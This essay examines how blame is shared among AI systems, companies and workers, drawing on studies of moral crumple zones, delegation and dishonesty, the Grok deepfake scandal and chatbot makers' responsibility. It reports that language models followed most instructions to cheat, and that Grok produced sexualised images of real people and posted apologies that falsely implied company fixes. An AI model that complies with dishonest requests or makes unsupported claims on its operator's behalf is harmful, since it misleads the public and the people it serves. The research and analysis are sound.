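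The drop in the company's share of blame may also result from measuring blame in shares. Suppose a participant would give the company 6 points of blame out of 7 and a plain program 2. As shares, these are 75 and 25 per cent. If a name and a guitar raise the AI's blame to 4 points, the company's share drops to 60 per cent, although the participant still gives it 6 points. Joo acknowledges that the results depend on how researchers measure blame, and notes that the company always received more blame than the AI.

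*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in the last of its three studies that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. People mainly blamed whoever had broken a norm, and a machine drew no more blame away from the other party than a human did.

Two burglars can each be fully to blame for the same burglary, so blame is not a fixed sum, although people sometimes treat it as one. In the same way, the manager and the software company can each owe a patient a full explanation. But compensation is a fixed sum, so if a court assigned a quarter of the damages to software that owns nothing, the patient would lose that quarter unless someone else had to cover it. Investigators' time is limited too, and a week spent on the agent's motives leaves less time for the manager's emails.

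### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest worker can absorb the blame even though she had little power to prevent the failure. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the worker protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times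 blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, writing before it was clear whether prosecutors would charge the safety driver. Löhr reports in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The driver's job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, so she may have deserved some of the blame, but that doesn't settle how much the people who designed the car and her job deserved.

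In these cases, people blame a human rather than the machine. After Three Mile Island, a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone, because its designers had thought of everything except what the operators would do. Treating an AI system as if it were a moral agent can have the same effect. If people credit the system with the judgment of an excellent colleague, they may conclude that the receptionist must have made the mistake.

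*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) supports part of Elish's account with experiments. Observers held people more responsible for an AI's mistakes if they could in theory have taken control, even when they had no time or ability to do so. A manual mode made the person seem more of a cause and made it easier to imagine them acting differently. People still wanted a manual mode, even when the AI was more efficient and the mode cost extra.

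A clinic that uses an AI system to propose appointment cancellations could easily shift blame onto its receptionist while trying to be careful. Suppose it adds an "approve" button, and each morning she has five minutes to check 43 proposed cancellations without seeing the patients' diagnoses. If a patient then misses a cancer check, people will blame her because she clicked the button. If the clinic wants her to be responsible for the list, it has to give her the diagnoses, an hour to read them and the authority to reject cancellations.

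Information about how an AI works can shift blame fairly or unfairly. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) reports two studies based on a mushroom-picking game in which an AI gave wrong classifications. Explanations of how the system worked reduced blame on the AI. In the follow-up study, blame on each party depended on how far people thought that party was obliged and able to prevent the mistake, and self-blame was linked to being able to recognise a wrong classification. Self-blame seems reasonable if an explanation really lets someone spot the error, but not if it only appears to.

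### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also use a machine to avoid blaming themselves. Joo describes an earlier study in which people who shared a decision with an AI tended to claim responsibility for good outcomes but not for bad ones. The manager might take credit for the shorter waiting times and blame the booking agent for the missed appointments.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people also behave worse when a machine acts for them. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so anyone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents regardless of the real rolls. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report for themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

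| How participants reported | What they did to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered a false number | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | Specified the false number for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing data to train a machine | Picked examples in which the reports were too high | About 50% |
| By setting a machine's goal on a dial | Turned it away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

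In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid spelling out the dishonest part. The manager's target worked rather like the dial. She would probably never have written "cancel the patients who need interpreters", but "shorten waiting times" led to that without her having to think about it.

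The figure for the dial needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reports, so the dial's design can't fully explain them.

It is less clear that participants felt less responsible, since the researchers asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern. The machines in these two studies were also simple programs without personalities, so participants had little reason to imagine them as people who could be guilty.

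A third study compared human and machine helpers directly. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans. In a later experiment on tax, participants requested slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 82.9 per cent of income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human helpers. This suggests that the vagueness of an instruction matters much more than whether a machine receives it.

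Human helpers obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models obeyed about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax task. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating most, and a general reminder about fairness was much less reliable.

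Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them less selfish in a game where group members contribute money to avoid a shared loss. The paper also cites an experiment in which people chose human delegates who would give the least to others. People used intermediaries to do unpleasant things long before they had software. What they do with a machine seems to depend on the task and on how clearly they have to state what they want.

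### Grok's apologies

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

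At a user's request, Grok also generated an apology for an image of two young girls. It began "I deeply regret" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted that xAI had not posted the apology and had been silent for days, but also said Grok had "admitted" generating the images.

Other newsrooms were less careful. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples, including a Reuters headline that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images" and a Newsweek headline in which Grok "Apologizes". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes to Grok a statement that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were fixing them. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reports that the company itself responded with "Legacy Media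 Lies".

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objects that newsrooms treated text generated by Grok as a corporate admission. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (Orland, 2026) reports that the same account soon also posted that the offending image was "just pixels" and that critics should perhaps log off. This is a good reason not to treat the first post as an admission, since anyone who takes it as evidence of remorse would also have to take the second as evidence of contempt.

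The lack of remorse behind Grok's apology matters less than the claim in it that someone was fixing the safeguards. Only people at xAI could know whether that was true, and a reader who learned it from Grok had nobody to ask about it the following week. A reporter could have written that xAI had not explained what went wrong and that its chatbot had generated an apology when a user asked for one.

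The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* more sensibly treated the airline's chatbot as part of the airline's website. By the same principle, xAI should be responsible for what Grok posts, including the apologies. But that responsibility doesn't mean xAI made those statements itself. Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about the airline's policy, and Grok's posts were equally poor evidence of what xAI knew or planned.

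Officials mostly went after the company or the service. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a Brazilian legislator called for an investigation of X and the suspension of Grok, though a German minister accused Grok itself of violating EU law. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reports that some countries banned the chatbot and that Musk added restrictions under pressure. So the apologies did not protect xAI for long, though they may have given it a few days of headlines about the chatbot's regrets.

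### The case against blaming machines

Some critics think cases like this are a reason to stop treating machines as moral agents. In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime (2011) asked why people perceive machines as moral agents. If the booking agent is an artifact, blaming it is like blaming a bridge that collapses. We learn more by asking who designed the bridge, who inspected it and who kept it open.

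In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool built by people with interests, often corporate ones. He thinks that the more we humanise AI, the more easily its creators can avoid responsibility. He attributes the habit partly to words such as "hallucinating" and "companion". He notes that we have no tradition of calling industrial machines "strong", although they lift far more than we can.

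He is right about the danger, but Joo's experiments only weakly support his prediction, and Facebook's case shows that companies can avoid responsibility without humanising anything. Changing the vocabulary would help most in sentences whose grammar hides a person, such as "Grok apologised" or "the algorithm decided".

Löhr doubts that we can describe conversations with chatbots as if the chatbots were tools. When a person makes a promise, she owes it to someone in particular, who can then hold her to it. If a chatbot promises a user a better recipe, Löhr thinks we can't make sense of the exchange without attributing that obligation to someone, and that the chatbot's owner is not a satisfactory substitute. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second.

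For most promises, the owner seems a better substitute than Löhr allows. If the software promises a patient a new appointment, the clinic can keep the promise by giving her one, and she can complain to the clinic if it doesn't. Remorse is harder to replace, since the manager can be sorry for what she did but not on the software's behalf. The patient loses little from this, provided the manager apologises for her own part.

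Defenders of as-if treatment can reply that people may still name the responsible humans within the fiction, as Fisher's allows. The manager could tell the patient, "Our booking agent let you down. I set its target, and I'm responsible for putting this right." Although the first sentence is make-believe, the patient learns from the second whom to hold to account.

Joo's third study is a partial test of this idea. Participants read about the company that had planned and funded the AI, the programmer who had built it, and a management team that shared the final decisions with the algorithm. Tony's personality still seemed to shift a little responsibility from the company to the AI. But the story only described people's jobs, without stating that the company had to answer for whatever Tony did. A researcher could test whether adding that statement removes the effect.

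### Novels, video games and chatbots

Voinea and colleagues combine a fictionalist account of chatbots with a firm view of who must answer for them. They begin with real deaths, including that of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot based on a fictional character. On their account, people who create something are responsible for harm it contributes to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen that kind of harm and taken steps to prevent it. They then compare the makers of three kinds of fiction:

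| Maker | Control after release | What the maker can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Almost none, short of a revised edition | Little about how readers will take the book |
| Game developer | Can change rules, fix faults and restrain players | Patterns such as harassment or addictive play |
| Chatbot company | Can change the character and its limits at any time | General kinds of harm, with evidence from individual conversations |

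Goethe couldn't observe his readers or change *Werther* while they were reading it. Riot Games, which makes the online game League of Legends, can detect abusive players and intervene. A chatbot company can do more, because it can often see that a conversation has turned to suicide and can change how the chatbot responds. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company changed the chatbots.

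A company might object that it can't predict what its chatbot will output and that users help write the story, which is the usual argument for a responsibility gap. Voinea and colleagues reply that a company doesn't need to predict the exact sentence. It can foresee that some lonely or suicidal users will become attached to a character designed to seem caring, so it should prepare for them. The company also chose the features that make the character hard to distinguish from a friend.

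This is a good reply for harms that a company knows about or should expect. But the monitoring that lets a company protect its users also lets it read their most private conversations. Voinea and colleagues don't think a company can escape blame by refusing to monitor conversations, since it can anticipate some dangers without doing so. They accept that some harms are unpredictable. But if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, they think withdrawing the chatbot may be the most responsible choice.

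The clinic's manager is more like the chatbot company than like Goethe, because she can read the log every morning, change the target and take away the agent's permission to cancel. Even if she calls the agent a careless clerk, she is the one who keeps using it.
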